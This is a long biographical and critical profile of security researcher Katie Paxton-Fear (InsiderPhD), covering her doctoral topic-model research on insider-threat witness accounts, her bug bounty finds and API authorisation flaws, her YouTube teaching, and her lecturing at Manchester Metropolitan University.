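# Katie Paxton-Fear (InsiderPhD): Her Career from Insider-Threat Research to API Security Education

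## From developer to doctor: research on insider threats at Cranfield, to 2021

Katie Paxton-Fear is a British security researcher and teacher who publishes online as InsiderPhD. She wrote her computer science dissertation at the University of Salford in 2017, and by March 2018 she had started a doctorate at Cranfield University on using computers to analyse written accounts of attacks by employees on their employers. In 2019 she found her first security flaws in commercial software and began using YouTube to teach others how to find them. She lectured in cyber security at Manchester Metropolitan University in the first half of the 2020s, and from 2023 she worked for the software and security companies Traceable, Harness and Semgrep. In March 2026 a Semgrep colleague listed her among the company's speakers in his newsletter, tl;dr sec.

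Most of her later work concerns APIs (application programming interfaces), the parts of programs that other programs send requests to. A phone app, for example, uses a server's API to fetch a customer's past orders. A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, such as read another customer's orders. Some organisations pay outsiders a "bug bounty" for reporting vulnerabilities under published rules. Her doctorate was instead on insider threat, the risk that an employee or other trusted person harms an organisation, on purpose or by accident. The handle @InsiderPhD almost certainly refers to her thesis topic, since it appears on her slides from March 2018, a year before she found her first vulnerability.

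### A late application

Much of this account of how she reached Cranfield comes from her own interviews, which differ slightly. When she was 16, a teacher urged her to do a doctorate. In Bugcrowd's *HackHer spotlight*, she recalls him arguing that a PhD student works on one beloved topic, becomes a world expert and never has to talk to anyone. She later found most of this to be untrue. She took a BTEC, a British vocational qualification, in games programming and then the Salford degree, in which she got a first, according to InsiderPhD's *About Me*, a page she wrote as a doctoral student. In her third year, well before she took up security, Salford also employed her part-time as a teaching assistant on the first-year programming course, where she ran workshops and marked students' demonstrations. She turned down a security course in her final year because, as she told Cybersecurity Magazine,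 it sounded hard.

Her dissertation was on Linear B, a script that Bronze Age scribes on Crete and the Greek mainland used to write an early form of Greek. Scholars deciphered it in the twentieth century without any parallel text in a known language. Alice Kober noticed that word endings changed in regular patterns, which suggested that certain signs shared a consonant or a vowel, and Michael Ventris arranged the signs in a grid on that basis. Paxton-Fear (2018), in *A Computational Decipherment of Linear B*, automated these steps. Her program compared every word with every other and counted how many signs matched from the start before the first mismatch. In English, "walk" and "walking" would score 4, while "walk" and "wanting" would score 2. A high score suggests that the two are grammatical forms of the same word. When she required four matching signs, all 12 candidates the program found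 were right. With three signs, 43 of 55 were right, and with two, 138 of 226 (61%).

The program then built a graph of signs that seemed to share a sound, and she seeded it with eight likely values, including "ni". In the finished grid, "ni" is in the row for "j" and its proper place is empty. She concluded that a computer can replicate the decipherment. That is fair, though the program followed steps whose result scholars already knew. In the abstract, Paxton-Fear looks ahead to undeciphered scripts such as Linear A, which have no known solution to check against.

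After graduating, she worked as a data scientist and developer for a utility broker, where she built a data warehouse, sales reports and machine learning models of sales performance. During her first developer job, criminals hit the company with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. She told Cybersecurity Magazine that she knew nothing about security at the time and that the staff's only solution was to cut off the server and hope. The incident made her curious, but she left the job because she was bored. On DNSFilter's podcast *dnsUNFILTERED*, she describes her main duty as warning the company's frightening owners that they were running out of sales data.

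By then it was November or December, and most doctoral programmes had closed. Her accounts of the remaining options differ. In The Daily Swig's *The YouTube cybersecurity educator on her journey into bug hunting*, published in September 2020, she said she could choose data science with security or data science with music, and thought security sounded more interesting. She later told Cybersecurity Magazine that the options were a doctorate in London, where she did not live, and one elsewhere. On the DNSFilter podcast, she said only security was still open. The first two versions are compatible if the music project was the London one. But she mentions a preference only in the earliest account, and her entry into security sounds more accidental with each retelling. She had a dissertation in 2017 and a Cranfield affiliation by March 2018, so her time as a full-time developer before the doctorate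 can have lasted only months.

Her co-authors throughout were Duncan Hodges of Cranfield and Oliver Buckley of the University of East Anglia. Buckley's CV lists a £125,000 grant from Dstl, the British Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, for a doctorate on insider threats and language processing. He does not name the student, but the subject and period match hers. She did not yet think of herself as a security researcher. "I was an AI person, applying that to cyber," she told Cybersecurity Magazine. A live hacking event partway through the doctorate changed her mind.

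### The trouble with catching an insider

An outsider who wants to steal from a company's network has to get in, look around and find something worth taking, and each step can leave traces. An employee already has a password and a reason to be there. *Connected events and malicious insiders* (Paxton-Fear, Hodges and Buckley, 2018) describes how this weakens the usual defence, software that records a baseline of normal activity and flags departures from it. If an insider is already stealing when the software records the baseline, the software will treat the theft as normal. It can also raise false alarms, since someone who suddenly opens a lot of valuable files may just have a new assignment.

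The first signs of an insider threat are often non-technical. In Infosec's podcast interview *Becoming an API security and bug bounty pro*, Paxton-Fear gives the example of someone complaining in the break room about missing a promotion again. Colleagues and human resources staff see such things, but server logs do not record them. Researchers had therefore built frameworks that cover the attacker's motives and behaviour as well as the technical steps of the attack and the organisation's weaknesses. She objected that these frameworks are static. They did not change when the COVID-19 pandemic sent staff home to work and altered the risks.

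Witnesses' knowledge also has to be put into a framework. An organisation can ask witnesses to fill in the framework themselves, but then people with no security training have to learn its categories, and they may distort their memories to fit them. Alternatively, an investigator can collect ordinary written accounts and sort the information into the categories, but this takes skill, and the investigator is liable to find what they expect from past cases. Paxton-Fear wanted to keep the ordinary accounts and have a computer do the sorting.

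### How a topic model sorts sentences

Her tool came from natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to analyse or produce human language. A topic model shows what a set of texts is about by grouping words that tend to occur together. The most common kind is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003.

LDA starts from a deliberately crude picture of writing. Each document is a mixture of topics, and each topic is a list of words with a probability attached to every one. To produce a word, a writer picks a topic according to the document's mixture and then picks a word from that topic's list. Word order plays no part. The chance of meeting a given word in a document is then

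P(word | document) = Σ over topics of P(word | topic) × P(topic | document)

In practice the researcher has only the documents and must infer the topics from them. She first removes words such as "the" and "of", which occur everywhere, and reduces "walked" and "walking" to "walk". She then chooses the number of topics, usually written k. The program starts with a rough guess at the topics and repeatedly adjusts both sets of probabilities until they account well for the words in the documents. The researcher doesn't specify what the topics should be, and the program produces them as numbered lists of words without names. A person might name a list headed by "cheque", "account" and "payment" "fraud".

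A small example with invented figures shows how a finished model places a sentence. Suppose a document is 40% topic A (payments) and 60% topic B (courts). The word "cheque" has probability 0.05 in A and 0.005 in B, so its probability in the document is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.005 = 0.023. Now take a sentence that boils down to "forge" and "cheque", where "forge" has probability 0.02 in A and 0.01 in B. If the whole sentence belongs to one topic, the scores are:

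- for A, 0.4 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0004
- for B, 0.6 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00003

Topic A accounts for about 93% of the total, so the method assigns the sentence to A, even though the document as a whole leans towards B. It would do the same if the split were 51 to 49, which matters for some of the errors below.

### The tax-office experiment

The main published test of the idea appeared in July 2020. In *Understanding Insider Threat Attacks using Natural Language Processing*, Paxton-Fear, Hodges and Buckley tried to map free-form witness accounts onto an existing framework. They first collected 2,700 news articles about many kinds of insider attack, from general outlets such as BBC News and specialist ones such as Naked Security, and used them to train the topic model.

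They then needed witness accounts of an attack. Real ones would have been hard to get, so they turned a documented fraud, in which a tax office manager wrote fraudulent cheques, into three audio recordings: a news report, a colleague's recollections and an IT professional's view. People working in each of those fields helped with the scripts. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, listened to the recordings or read them as text, then retold the story in any style they liked, including bullet points. This produced 107 retellings.

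The framework and the fraud case both came from a 2014 paper by Jason Nurse and colleagues, including Buckley. The framework has headings for the attacker (personality, motive, skills, past behaviour), the attack and its steps, the organisation's assets and weaknesses, and the event that triggered the attack. Five security researchers labelled each sentence in a subset of the retellings, 40% of the data according to the paper's diagram, with one of these headings. They settled disagreements by majority.

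The coded sentences had two uses. The first was to help choose k, the number of topics. Paxton-Fear and colleagues reasoned that two sentences under the same human heading should fall into the same computed topic, or into two topics where one contains the other, and they tuned the model towards that. They ended with 370 topics, many of which stay empty when the subject is a single crime. They give no formula for the tuning score, so how it led to 370 is unclear. A single huge topic would have put every matching pair together, so something else must have pushed the number up.

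The second step was to name the topics. The model assigned every sentence in the 107 retellings to its most likely topic. If a topic contained a sentence that the researchers had coded as "attack step", the topic and its uncoded sentences got the same label.

Some of the results are persuasive. Topic 132 gathered sentences about poor auditing and the office's paper-based records. This matches the 2014 framework, which had listed easily manipulated manual records and inadequate security around them among the organisation's weaknesses. The model also made distinctions that the human coders had not. It split the manager's personality into two topics, one about her kindness and influence over colleagues and the other describing her as "quirky" and "flaky". It also separated what happened to her from what happened to the organisation, while the framework had a single heading for outcomes.

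In Topic 84, the method included a sentence that didn't belong. Most of the topic's sentences describe the manager's exposure, the investigation, the court case and the fine, but the last is about the computer system, which was hard to use and which staff found a burden. Paxton-Fear and colleagues call it a clear outlier. They suggest linking the different names for the same people across sentences, drawing the links as a graph, and dropping any sentence that isn't connected to the rest. Other topics fell under two headings or none.

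They also tried to recover the structure of the story. Whenever a sentence from one topic followed a sentence from another, they drew an arrow between the two topics. When they combined all the retellings, the graph strongly linked the steps of the attack to the asset under attack and to the attacker's skills, and the triggering event to the attack itself. They rightly call this approach naive. People often tell a story in order, but a sentence about someone's character may come anywhere, and the order of two sentences doesn't establish that one event caused the other.

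### How far the result goes

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the abstract, where Paxton-Fear and colleagues write that they "successfully mapped" the accounts to the framework. All of it concerns one crime, which the framework's creators had already used to illustrate the framework, so the two were known to fit well from the start. The 107 retellings also descend from the same three recordings. Their writers had the same facts and probably borrowed some of the same words, which makes sentences easy for a topic model to group. Real witnesses would each know a different part of the story, and some would be wrong.

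The paper also gives no accuracy score. It shows topics that worked and a few that did not, but not how common each kind is. The team had human codes for part of the retellings, so it could have labelled the topics using some of the coded sentences and counted how often the computer's labels matched the human ones on the rest. Instead, it used the same coded sentences to help set the number of topics and then to name them, so the method itself produces some of the agreement between computer and coders.

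Paxton-Fear and colleagues anticipate part of this. They stress that the model learned its topics only from news articles, not the retellings, so the groups of words were not fitted to the tax-office case. This is a good answer for the word lists, but it does not cover the choice of k or the labels. On k, they reply that they could have used other researchers' published methods for choosing the number without human coding. They could have, but they report no such run, and it would have been worth knowing whether the topics stayed much the same. They concede that labelling from a small coded subset is not always accurate. They also suggest that topics matching no heading may point to something missing from the framework. Some may, as the split between the two kinds of outcome did, but others could equally be noise, and one case is not enough to tell which.

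Few researchers have built on the paper, which had six citations according to a March 2026 copy of its record at the University of East Anglia.

### The thesis, and what became of it

The thesis brought the method closer to something an investigator could use by adding clues about time, cause and narrative to the topics, so that events can be placed on a timeline or in a chain of causes. Paxton-Fear, Hodges and Buckley presented this part of the work at a conference in *Visualising an insider threat incident from witness reports using natural language processing*. In the paper, an investigator looks at a picture of the incident and asks what the insider wanted, which assets they went after, whether any security controls stood in the way and how the insider got round them. The answers might lead the organisation to restrict access to a system or buy a new safeguard. A related 2019 poster by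 the same three researchers, *Increasing the accessibility of NLP techniques for Defence and Security*, describes a website where people who do not program could build and inspect topic models. The website ran on an API, a term the poster defines in a box marked "Jargon".

She calls the work as a whole a proof of concept in her thesis, and the same phrase appears in the conference abstract. A working product would still have needed proper software and training for its users.

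She was still working towards her doctorate in September 2020 and expected to submit in 2021. Her Manchester Metropolitan University staff profile, *Dr Katie Paxton-Fear*, lists the degree as a PhD in Defence and Security. Interviews and speaker biographies usually give the subject instead. Bugcrowd has "AI and cybersecurity", and The BlueHat Podcast's *Beyond the Code* combines the two. Both are reasonable descriptions of the research.

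In *An analysis of the writing of 'suicide cult' members*, Hodges and Paxton-Fear (2021) used computers to study the book and website of Heaven's Gate, an American group whose members killed themselves in the belief that UFOs would carry them away. Thirty-nine people died in a mansion near San Diego in March 1997, as The Establishment's *What Ever Happened To Mass Cult Suicides?* (2017) recounts, not in 1995 as the paper's abstract states. Hodges and Paxton-Fear found that the group's texts were accessible at first, to attract recruits, and grew more complex as their purpose shifted to strengthening members' belief. They then compared these texts, most of them by the two leaders, with members' "exit statements" to see which of the leaders' ideas had taken hold. As in the insider-threat research, they looked for what recurs across many people's accounts of the same thing.

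Paxton-Fear did not continue the insider research. She told Infosec that academic projects often go "dead" after three years of full-time work, and that she was completely okay with this because her interests had changed. The technique has also become dated. She remembers when almost nobody had heard of NLP, whereas now her mother, who is scared of computers, knows about ChatGPT. An investigator can give a large language model from 2025 or 2026 a witness statement and the framework's headings and get a label for every sentence, without gathering news articles or choosing k. The labels would still need checking against human ones, a test missing from the 2020 paper.

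The doctorate influenced her later career less than her online name, InsiderPhD, suggests. She told Cybersecurity Magazine that it had not shaped her hacking, apart from giving her a habit of taking careful, searchable notes. She credits her developer job instead. When she looks at an unfamiliar application, she asks herself how she would have built it and where she would have made the mistake.

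## Bug bounties and the InsiderPhD channel, from 2019

Paxton-Fear reported her first vulnerabilities on 8 June 2019 at a live hacking event in London, where invited hackers tested Uber's systems with its permission. The host was HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes for other organisations. HackerOne's *Bug bounty hackers earn $375,000 in awards during London Live Hacking event* (2019) gives the rewards as $500 to $50,000 for each valid finding. Paxton-Fear attended through a mentoring scheme for beginners, which friends had pressed her to apply for. She told Cybersecurity Magazine that she went mostly to see them and to help another PhD student get a place. On the train, she warned this student that they would find nothing.

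The mentees first spent half an hour on setting up Burp Suite, a program that shows each request a browser or app sends to a server and lets the user alter it. They spent the next half hour on reconnaissance, the search for parts of a system worth testing. According to *Meet the hacker* (Hammond, 2021), Paxton-Fear noticed an exposed API that accepted PUT requests, which change stored data. She removed the cookies, which tell a server which user is logged in, and the request still worked when she sent it again. She told Michael Fey, on a podcast from the software company 1Password, that her Uber finds let her change the price of somebody else's ride, even to a negative number, though she didn't know whether a negative fare would have gone through (Marshall, 2023, *'Of equal merit to taking drugs'*).

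Paxton-Fear told Cybersecurity Magazine that she found two valid vulnerabilities, but on DNSFilter's podcast she mentions only the first, which she calls very minor and which earned her $1,000. *London Called, Hackers Answered*, a HackerOne blog post by johnk, also credits her with two valid reports, so the podcast probably just gives a shorter version. The $1,000 is near the bottom of the range, which seems low for a flaw that gave control over strangers' fares. Perhaps the fare flaw was the second one, or Uber concluded that no altered price would have reached a customer.

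She had built websites and APIs for a living, and she found the first flaw by thinking of a mistake she might have made herself. She likes to say that she knew nothing about hacking that day, but a beginner who has never programmed is unlikely to get the same result.

HackerOne then flew her to Las Vegas for a larger event in August 2019. johnk's *Bringing the Heat to Vegas* says the event paired five mentees with four mentors and that its targets included GitHub and Verizon Media. She found two more vulnerabilities there, both in Yahoo. Verizon Media owned Yahoo at the time, so the separate mentions of the two companies in her interviews and biographies may refer partly to the same reports. She found no vulnerabilities in Vancouver that September. Her *Through a Hacker's Eyes* describes what she did instead, including a one-to-one lesson from the hacker STÖK on race conditions, flaws that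 appear when requests arrive at almost the same moment. HackerOne's *Live hacking the U.S. Air Force, UK Ministry of Defence* records that she was on a panel as a former mentee at the Los Angeles event in November.

On her website, Paxton-Fear also lists the US Department of Defense among the organisations to which she has reported vulnerabilities, but she doesn't describe the flaws. Her total is uncertain. Metacast's *Katie Paxton-Fear* (2022) puts it at more than 30 vulnerabilities since 2019, while Infosec introduced her in 2024 as having found bugs in over 30 companies. The second figure may be a misstatement of the first. Either total is that of a part-time bug hunter; by comparison, hackers in Las Vegas submitted more than a thousand reports in three days.

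### An order number and a missing check

She told Infosec that about 60% of her findings involve permissions, where she can see or change something her account should not be able to. Another 20% are flaws in an application's business logic, the rules it follows. The rest come from helping other hackers with their bugs.

An invented example shows how a permission flaw works. An online shop has stored Alice's order as number 1001 and Bob's as number 1002. Alice logs in and opens her order, and the app sends the server a request for order 1001 with her cookie attached. She changes the number to 1002 and sends the request again. The faulty server goes through three steps:

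1. Does the cookie belong to a logged-in user? Yes, Alice.
2. Does order 1002 exist? Yes.
3. Send order 1002.

Alice now has Bob's address and a list of what he bought. The server established who she was (authentication) but not whether she may see this order (authorisation). The missing check belongs between steps 2 and 3:

`if order.customer_id != current_user.id: refuse the request`

The server has to take the user's identity from the login session, because Alice can alter anything else in the request. Long random order numbers would make Bob's number harder to guess, but anyone who had it could still open his order. The shop also needs the check everywhere it accepts an order number, including requests to cancel an order or change its delivery address, because missing even one place leaves the flaw.

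Security researchers call this an insecure direct object reference (IDOR) or, in APIs, broken object-level authorisation. In The Daily Swig's *'Never stop learning', Swig readers told during Q&A session*, Paxton-Fear recommended it as a first bug for beginners because it is common and finding it takes perseverance more than technical skill. She tests for it by signing up for two accounts and trying to act on account A with account B's cookies. The first Uber flaw was cruder, since the server accepted the request with no cookies.

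She gives two explanations for why APIs have so many of these flaws. The first is that developers assume nobody outside will use an API, or put off securing it. The second is that authentication has common standards, such as OAuth, but she sees no equivalent for authorisation, so each team builds its own. Doerrfeld (2024), in *How to Break APIs*, also reports her complaint that companies rush APIs into production. The second explanation seems stronger, because no general standard could specify that order 1002 is Bob's, so even a careful team has to write that rule itself.

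Her method suits this kind of flaw. She starts by pressing every button in an application to see what it does, then guesses what lies behind it. An airline booking site, for example, must have a database with a list of passengers, so she asks whether she can get the list. She told Bugcrowd that she is a "low-tool hacker" who needs little more than a way to see requests and responses. She also uses Python, and in 2021 she recommended Kiterunner, a tool that searches for API addresses. johnk reports in *Hacker Spotlight* that she works on one bounty programme at a time and prefers targets small enough to hold in her head.

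Finding business logic flaws takes the same guesswork about what a developer had in mind. One of her standard questions is what happens if she adds minus one of an item to a shopping cart. If the cart holds a £100 jacket and she adds minus one pair of £60 shoes, the shop adds up the prices correctly and charges £40, because no rule requires a quantity to be at least one. She also retells a HackerOne story about an Uber driver who discovered that driving very slowly down a street could trigger surge pricing. He contacted customer support, who sent him to the bug bounty programme.

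### Why scanners have struggled

Scanners can detect some vulnerabilities from the server's response. To look for SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an input box, a scanner can send a quotation mark and check for a database error. Alice's altered request returns an ordinary order, so a scanner cannot detect a problem without information that the order is Bob's. Testers can give it two accounts to compare, but it also needs information about what the accounts are meant to share, such as a family's joint basket. A tool that analyzes source code has to detect that a check is missing, but the check may be in another file. For a business logic flaw, the developers may never have written down the rule that a tool would need to check.

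Large language models reduce this obstacle. A model can infer from a name such as "customer_id" who should own an order, and an AI agent can then open two accounts and try the switch. In 2020, Paxton-Fear told The Daily Swig that AI would not replace bug hunting because it would need a lot of data from bug hunters, who would not hand it over. That argument is much weaker now, because hunters publish many of their finds and general models learn from those write-ups as well as from ordinary code.

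The flaws have persisted since these tools arrived. *Issue 285* of APIsecurity.io, a newsletter Paxton-Fear recommends, describes how the researcher Alex Schapiro found API flaws in Avelo Airlines' reservation system that exposed millions of passenger records. Semgrep (2026), announcing a March event with her, put broken object-level authorisation first in its list of API abuses that matter more as companies adopt AI. Semgrep sells software for finding vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in the warning. Neither example shows how many such flaws AI tools now catch before release. Measuring that would require running the tools on applications with known missing checks and counting the misses and false alarms.

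### The runway

In 2024 Paxton-Fear turned some of her favourite finds into a talk, *I'm an API Hacker*, for the RSA Conference, a large security gathering in San Francisco. The rest of the title gives the range of targets as "from the Military to AI". She gave the talk again at that year's API Summit, hosted by the software company Kong, which describes it as covering four of her best bug bounty finds, how she made them and how anyone could. Kong doesn't identify the four, though the military one is presumably a report to the Department of Defense. According to Kong's description, she argues that hackers rarely need brilliant techniques because developers make silly mistakes and forget things. In her professional profile, reproduced in Stackforce's *Katie Paxton-Fear*, she says the talk was voted one of RSA's top sessions.

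Her most dramatic example of a silly mistake concerns an airport runway, and she has told it in at least three ways. In 2020 she called it a business logic error that let her lengthen or shorten a runway, and said a Boeing 747 might then be unable to stop in time. On DNSFilter's podcast, she said the API powered airports and did not check whether she had a genuine account. In Marshall's 2023 article, which has the most detailed and least alarming account, the system was a website for air shows where people filled in a form that included a runway length for an aircraft. The site had no proper accounts, so anyone who knew a person's email address and knew they had made a request could open the form and edit it.

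By that description, it is an access control flaw similar to the one in the shop example. The danger depends on what happened to the form afterwards. Pilots and organisers have other sources for the length of a runway, and a crash could have happened only if they had all missed the wrong figure. She doesn't name the website or its owner in these interviews, and there is no public disclosure record to compare them with, so her account is the only evidence for the story. On the podcast, she says that the technical explanation is boring while "I could have crashed an aeroplane" sounds far better, and jokes that her job is "making myself sound more impressive than I actually am".

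She has also described a find that was, by contrast, technically interesting. An error message led her to a flaw several layers down, in software that the target used only indirectly. In the 1Password interview, she said it gave her "huge hacker vibes".

### A course that universities did not offer

Paxton-Fear started her YouTube channel because of what she saw at the Las Vegas event. Some of the other mentees worked in application security but were struggling to find a bug, and she realised she was slightly ahead of them. Many of them could not work out how to use Burp Suite, which had confused her too. When she got home, she made a video explaining what each tab was for. The first hacker to share it was TomNomNom, who had won the top prize at the London event. She published under her hacking name, InsiderPhD, a pun on "inside a PhD".

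Paxton-Fear saw little material for someone looking for a first bug. Beginners could learn how to install Burp Suite, and experts published accounts of earning $300,000 from a single flaw. She wanted to make the "bug bounty 101" course that no university taught. Her videos are like lectures, and she wants viewers to take notes and set aside an hour to study. She told Bugcrowd that most online content is too quick and too focused on results. She plans each video as a mind map that ends with what the viewer should be able to do. She also picks topics that she had to learn herself, because she thinks those lessons are more likely to connect with viewers.

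In 2021 her most-watched video was "Choosing your target", about picking a bounty programme. She thought it was popular because successful hunters leave that step out of their write-ups, sometimes because a company had invited them privately. By 2024 she had remade her video on API hacking, which is closer to her speciality, with examples from her own recent finds. She recommends two playlists for newcomers, one on API hacking and one called "Now That's What I Call Bug Bounty 2020". She advises against starting with her earliest videos because "they're bad".

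Many beginners train on capture-the-flag games, which are hacking puzzles with planted flaws. Paxton-Fear told HackerOne that she would like to see a realistic one, a whole web application with a single minor bug, because newcomers are not used to searching software with so few flaws.

The channel had nearly 16,000 subscribers in September 2020. Her website later listed an audience of over 30,000, and Infosec said in 2024 that she had taught 70,000 people. She told Cybersecurity Magazine that she had about 90,000 subscribers. That interview dates from November 2024 at the earliest, because it gives a job title she took up that month. These numbers show her reach, but a subscriber may not have watched even an hour of lessons. The evidence that her teaching works is thinner and comes from Paxton-Fear herself, who said in 2020 that some of her followers had become much better bug hunters than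 she was.

### Checking other people's reports

Paxton-Fear credits the channel with getting her several jobs. In March 2021, when she was already lecturing, she joined Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne, as an application security engineer. She worked in triage, checking hackers' reports before clients saw them. She reproduced the reported flaws, rated their severity, mediated disagreements between hackers and clients, and reviewed other triagers' work. She had talked to people about triage at the Vancouver event, eighteen months before joining Bugcrowd, and found it very interesting.

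In August 2021 she became technical community manager at Bugcrowd, a title that SC Media's *Katie Paxton-Fear* confirms. She produced technical material for Bugcrowd's hackers and tried to attract and keep good ones. According to her profile, she left in November 2021. Metacast still gave her the Bugcrowd title in August 2022, probably from an old biography.

Working in triage changed her advice to hunters. On 1Password's podcast, she said that bounty programmes receive a lot of spam and that many people lie about how serious their bugs are. She now tells hunters to admit when a bug is minor, give exact steps for reproducing it and make sure the client understands what an attacker could do with it. She also tells them to be ready for the client not to care.

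## Lecturing at Manchester Metropolitan University, 2021 to 2025

Paxton-Fear had been a lecturer in cyber security at Manchester Metropolitan University for about two months when she joined Bugcrowd in March 2021. A copy of her professional profile on Stackforce dates the lectureship from January 2021 to August 2025. She then advised on the university's BSc in Cyber Security until January 2026. Her university staff page confirms the lectureship but gives no dates. The start date fits *Security-focused Prototyping* (Attwood, Onumah and colleagues, 2021), a draft paper from mid-March 2021 that lists her under the university's address.

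She taught ethical hacking, web application security, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems) and introductory security. Her students included undergraduates, master's students and degree apprentices, who study while working for an employer. She also supervised research projects and led the BSc programme, though she gives no dates for that role. She had expected to lecture for her whole career. By the time she spoke to Cybersecurity Magazine, she was a researcher at the API security company Traceable and called teaching "my part-time job".

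### One vulnerability, any format

She has spoken about her teaching mostly on DNSFilter's podcast, recorded after she joined Semgrep in July 2025. Her students watch a lot of YouTube, so she thinks a lecture now has to entertain as well as inform. She complains that some colleagues assume paying students will listen to them "waffle for an hour".

For one assignment, Paxton-Fear asked students to explain a vulnerability in any format they liked. She wanted them to have something to show employers, and hoped each would find a part of security interesting enough to carry them through the last months of the degree, which she calls a slog. Many handed in ordinary academic reports, to her disappointment. One student built and published a deliberately vulnerable website that was part tutorial and part lab. Another made a YouTube video in which he suddenly turned to a second camera to give a legal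 disclaimer, when she had expected an advert. On a different course, a student made a game about the security controls in people's lives.

In the last year of the free format, she received "a ton" of obviously AI-generated work. Many of her colleagues were angry with students for using AI, but she doesn't really blame them, because anyone with a big deadline would take the shortcut. She objected to writing feedback that no human would read. She says that even a student who did read it could learn nothing, because the comments are about choices the AI made. Her argument is convincing for comments on structure or style, but less so for factual errors, since a student who submits a wrong description of a flaw can still learn from the correction.

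The next year's students had to make a TikTok video about a vulnerability. Paxton-Fear deducted marks for videos over three minutes and banned AI-generated voices. She reasoned that AI produces too much text to read out in three minutes, so students would have to cut it, and that they would hear how odd it sounded as they read it aloud and change the wording. She also wanted to teach them to say more with fewer words, because she thinks university trains students to do the opposite.

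The time limit is a weak defence against chatbot-written scripts. Three minutes of speech is about 450 words, and a student can ask a chatbot for a script of that length. The voice rule is stronger because the student has to read the script aloud, but people can read fluently about things they don't understand, and voice-cloning software can imitate the student. A few unscripted questions after each video would test understanding better but would take more staff time.

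Other lecturers have chosen closer supervision. In The Irish Times' *‘It’s a monster’* (2025), Professor Des Fitzgerald describes marking sociology essays about death that kept mentioning Ancient Egypt, which he had not taught. The students had used ChatGPT to brainstorm. He has since replaced take-home essays with open-book essays written in class with a lecturer present, which he says has reduced the use of AI but not ended it. Paxton-Fear's students worked with less supervision, so some AI-written scripts probably got through, though an essay written in class is not much use in a portfolio.

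She thinks lecturers share the blame. On the podcast, she quotes a joke that a lecture gets material from speaker to listener without either having to think about it. In her view, lecturers have "got off easy" by delivering the same material every year, and AI now forces them to think about the work they set and why a student would want to do it.

The university turned down her most unusual proposal, to let students hack the website where she recorded their marks. She argued that an ethical hacking course is meant to teach people to find vulnerabilities, so a student who broke in and changed a grade had met the learning objective. She also considered offering it as extra credit and letting students keep the new grade, "assuming it wasn't insane". She doesn't give the university's reasons, but it was probably concerned that the site held other students' grades and that the first student to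 get in could tell everyone else how. A copy of the site with invented records would have protected the real grades, but students could still have shared the method.

### The teacher as mentor

Paxton-Fear would like teachers and students to become more like mentors and mentees. She thinks a student who enjoys forensics, the examination of computers for evidence, should have a teacher who knows this and can recommend something to read. She says that when students needed reassurance that they were technical enough for the degree, she promised to break the material down and asked what interested them most.

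Other students need the opposite. A mature student who used to work in networking boasted to Paxton-Fear's class that he had finished a programming assignment in an hour at 2 a.m. The following week, he asked her how to complain about the lecturer who had given him a bad grade. In front of his friends, she reminded him of his boast and asked whether finishing so quickly might be related to the grade.

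She tells this story to show what AI cannot do for a student. She thinks a chatbot can pretend to be a friend but will only ever encourage people, whereas a mentor also challenges them. This overstates the difference, because a chatbot can criticise work if asked. But this student didn't think he needed criticism, and she could challenge him because she remembered what he had said a week earlier.

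She raises the main objection herself: "you cannot scale it at all". She had about 300 students and barely knew all their names. Half an hour with each would take 150 hours, or about four working weeks. She got to know the ones who came to talk after lectures, and she still advises some who have graduated. This favours confident students over those who are struggling and too embarrassed to say so, who may need a mentor more.

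Little evidence supports her methods beyond her own account. Her most checkable claim is that some students later gave conference talks based on their submissions, but she doesn't name the students or the conferences. She offers no marks or survey results. She also says her colleagues looked at her as if she were insane when she suggested the TikTok assignment. Her appointments as programme lead and later as adviser suggest that the university valued her, but they don't show that students learn more from making a video than from writing a report. A fair test would split a class between the two formats and, a month later, ask everyone to find and explain the same flaw in an unfamiliar program.

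### Getting into security and staying there

While working on a cyber security degree, Paxton-Fear told people that they did not need one. She told Cybersecurity Magazine that it is "100%" a misconception that the field requires a PhD, and that most senior people have no security degree because such degrees did not exist when they were students. A degree can be an affordable way into the field in Britain and much of Europe, but professional certificates may make more financial sense in the United States. She loved university but says she has never passed an exam, which is hard to reconcile with her first-class degree unless Salford assessed her almost entirely on coursework.

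She thinks joining the security community is the one step newcomers cannot skip, because people often get jobs more through their contacts than their knowledge. She suggests that newcomers go to a local conference and tell the organisers they are nervous and attending for the first time, since organisers will often introduce them to people. Those without a local scene can join online groups, including the year-round ones attached to the DEF CON conference. People usually find a mentor through these contacts without having to ask.

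Her own career supports this advice, since friends pressed her into attending the London event where she found her first vulnerabilities. But hiring through acquaintances favours people who resemble those already in the field. She partly addresses this problem by saying that women and other underrepresented groups need sponsors as well as mentors, an idea she credits to her fellow hacker Dawn. A mentor gives advice, which helps most early in a career. A sponsor, such as a manager, takes a risk on someone by giving them opportunities and speaking up for them in meetings they don't attend. She thinks the industry supports women fairly well at entry level but much less after their first job. She also tells women who feel guilty about using women-in-computing groups to take the advantage, because they have had enough disadvantages.

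She considers discrimination morally wrong, and she also makes a security argument for diverse hiring. She gives the example of Facebook, which could not understand why women in India were leaving their profile pictures blank. When the company asked, it learned that the women feared someone would steal the pictures to set up fake accounts. Its staff, whom she describes as mostly men in San Francisco or Seattle, had not seen this as a security risk. "We cannot secure things unless we understand the threat model," she says, meaning who might attack whom and how. She concludes that to understand it for the whole world, "we need to hire the entire world".

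The example supports a weaker conclusion than hers. Facebook found the answer by asking its users, not by hiring them, and no company can employ someone from every group it serves. But Facebook asked only after noticing blank pictures it couldn't explain, and many threats leave no such visible sign. A colleague who had faced the same risk might have raised it while the feature was still being designed.

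### Prototypes for small firms

At Manchester, Paxton-Fear also belonged to a research group on the security of connected infrastructure, including the Internet of Things (physical devices that send and receive data over a network). She and Rupak Kharel supervised the prototyping study, and she also helped to edit the paper. Sam Attwood carried out the investigation and wrote the first draft.

Attwood and colleagues wanted to help small companies that cannot afford to build security into software from the start. They cite a survey of 46 organisations in which only about 10%, the most technically sophisticated, followed a formal model for secure development. Three well-known models, including Microsoft's, describe what developers should do but not how to do it. The researchers were also working on the Greater Manchester Cyber Foundry, a European-funded project that built demonstration software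 for local firms on short deadlines.

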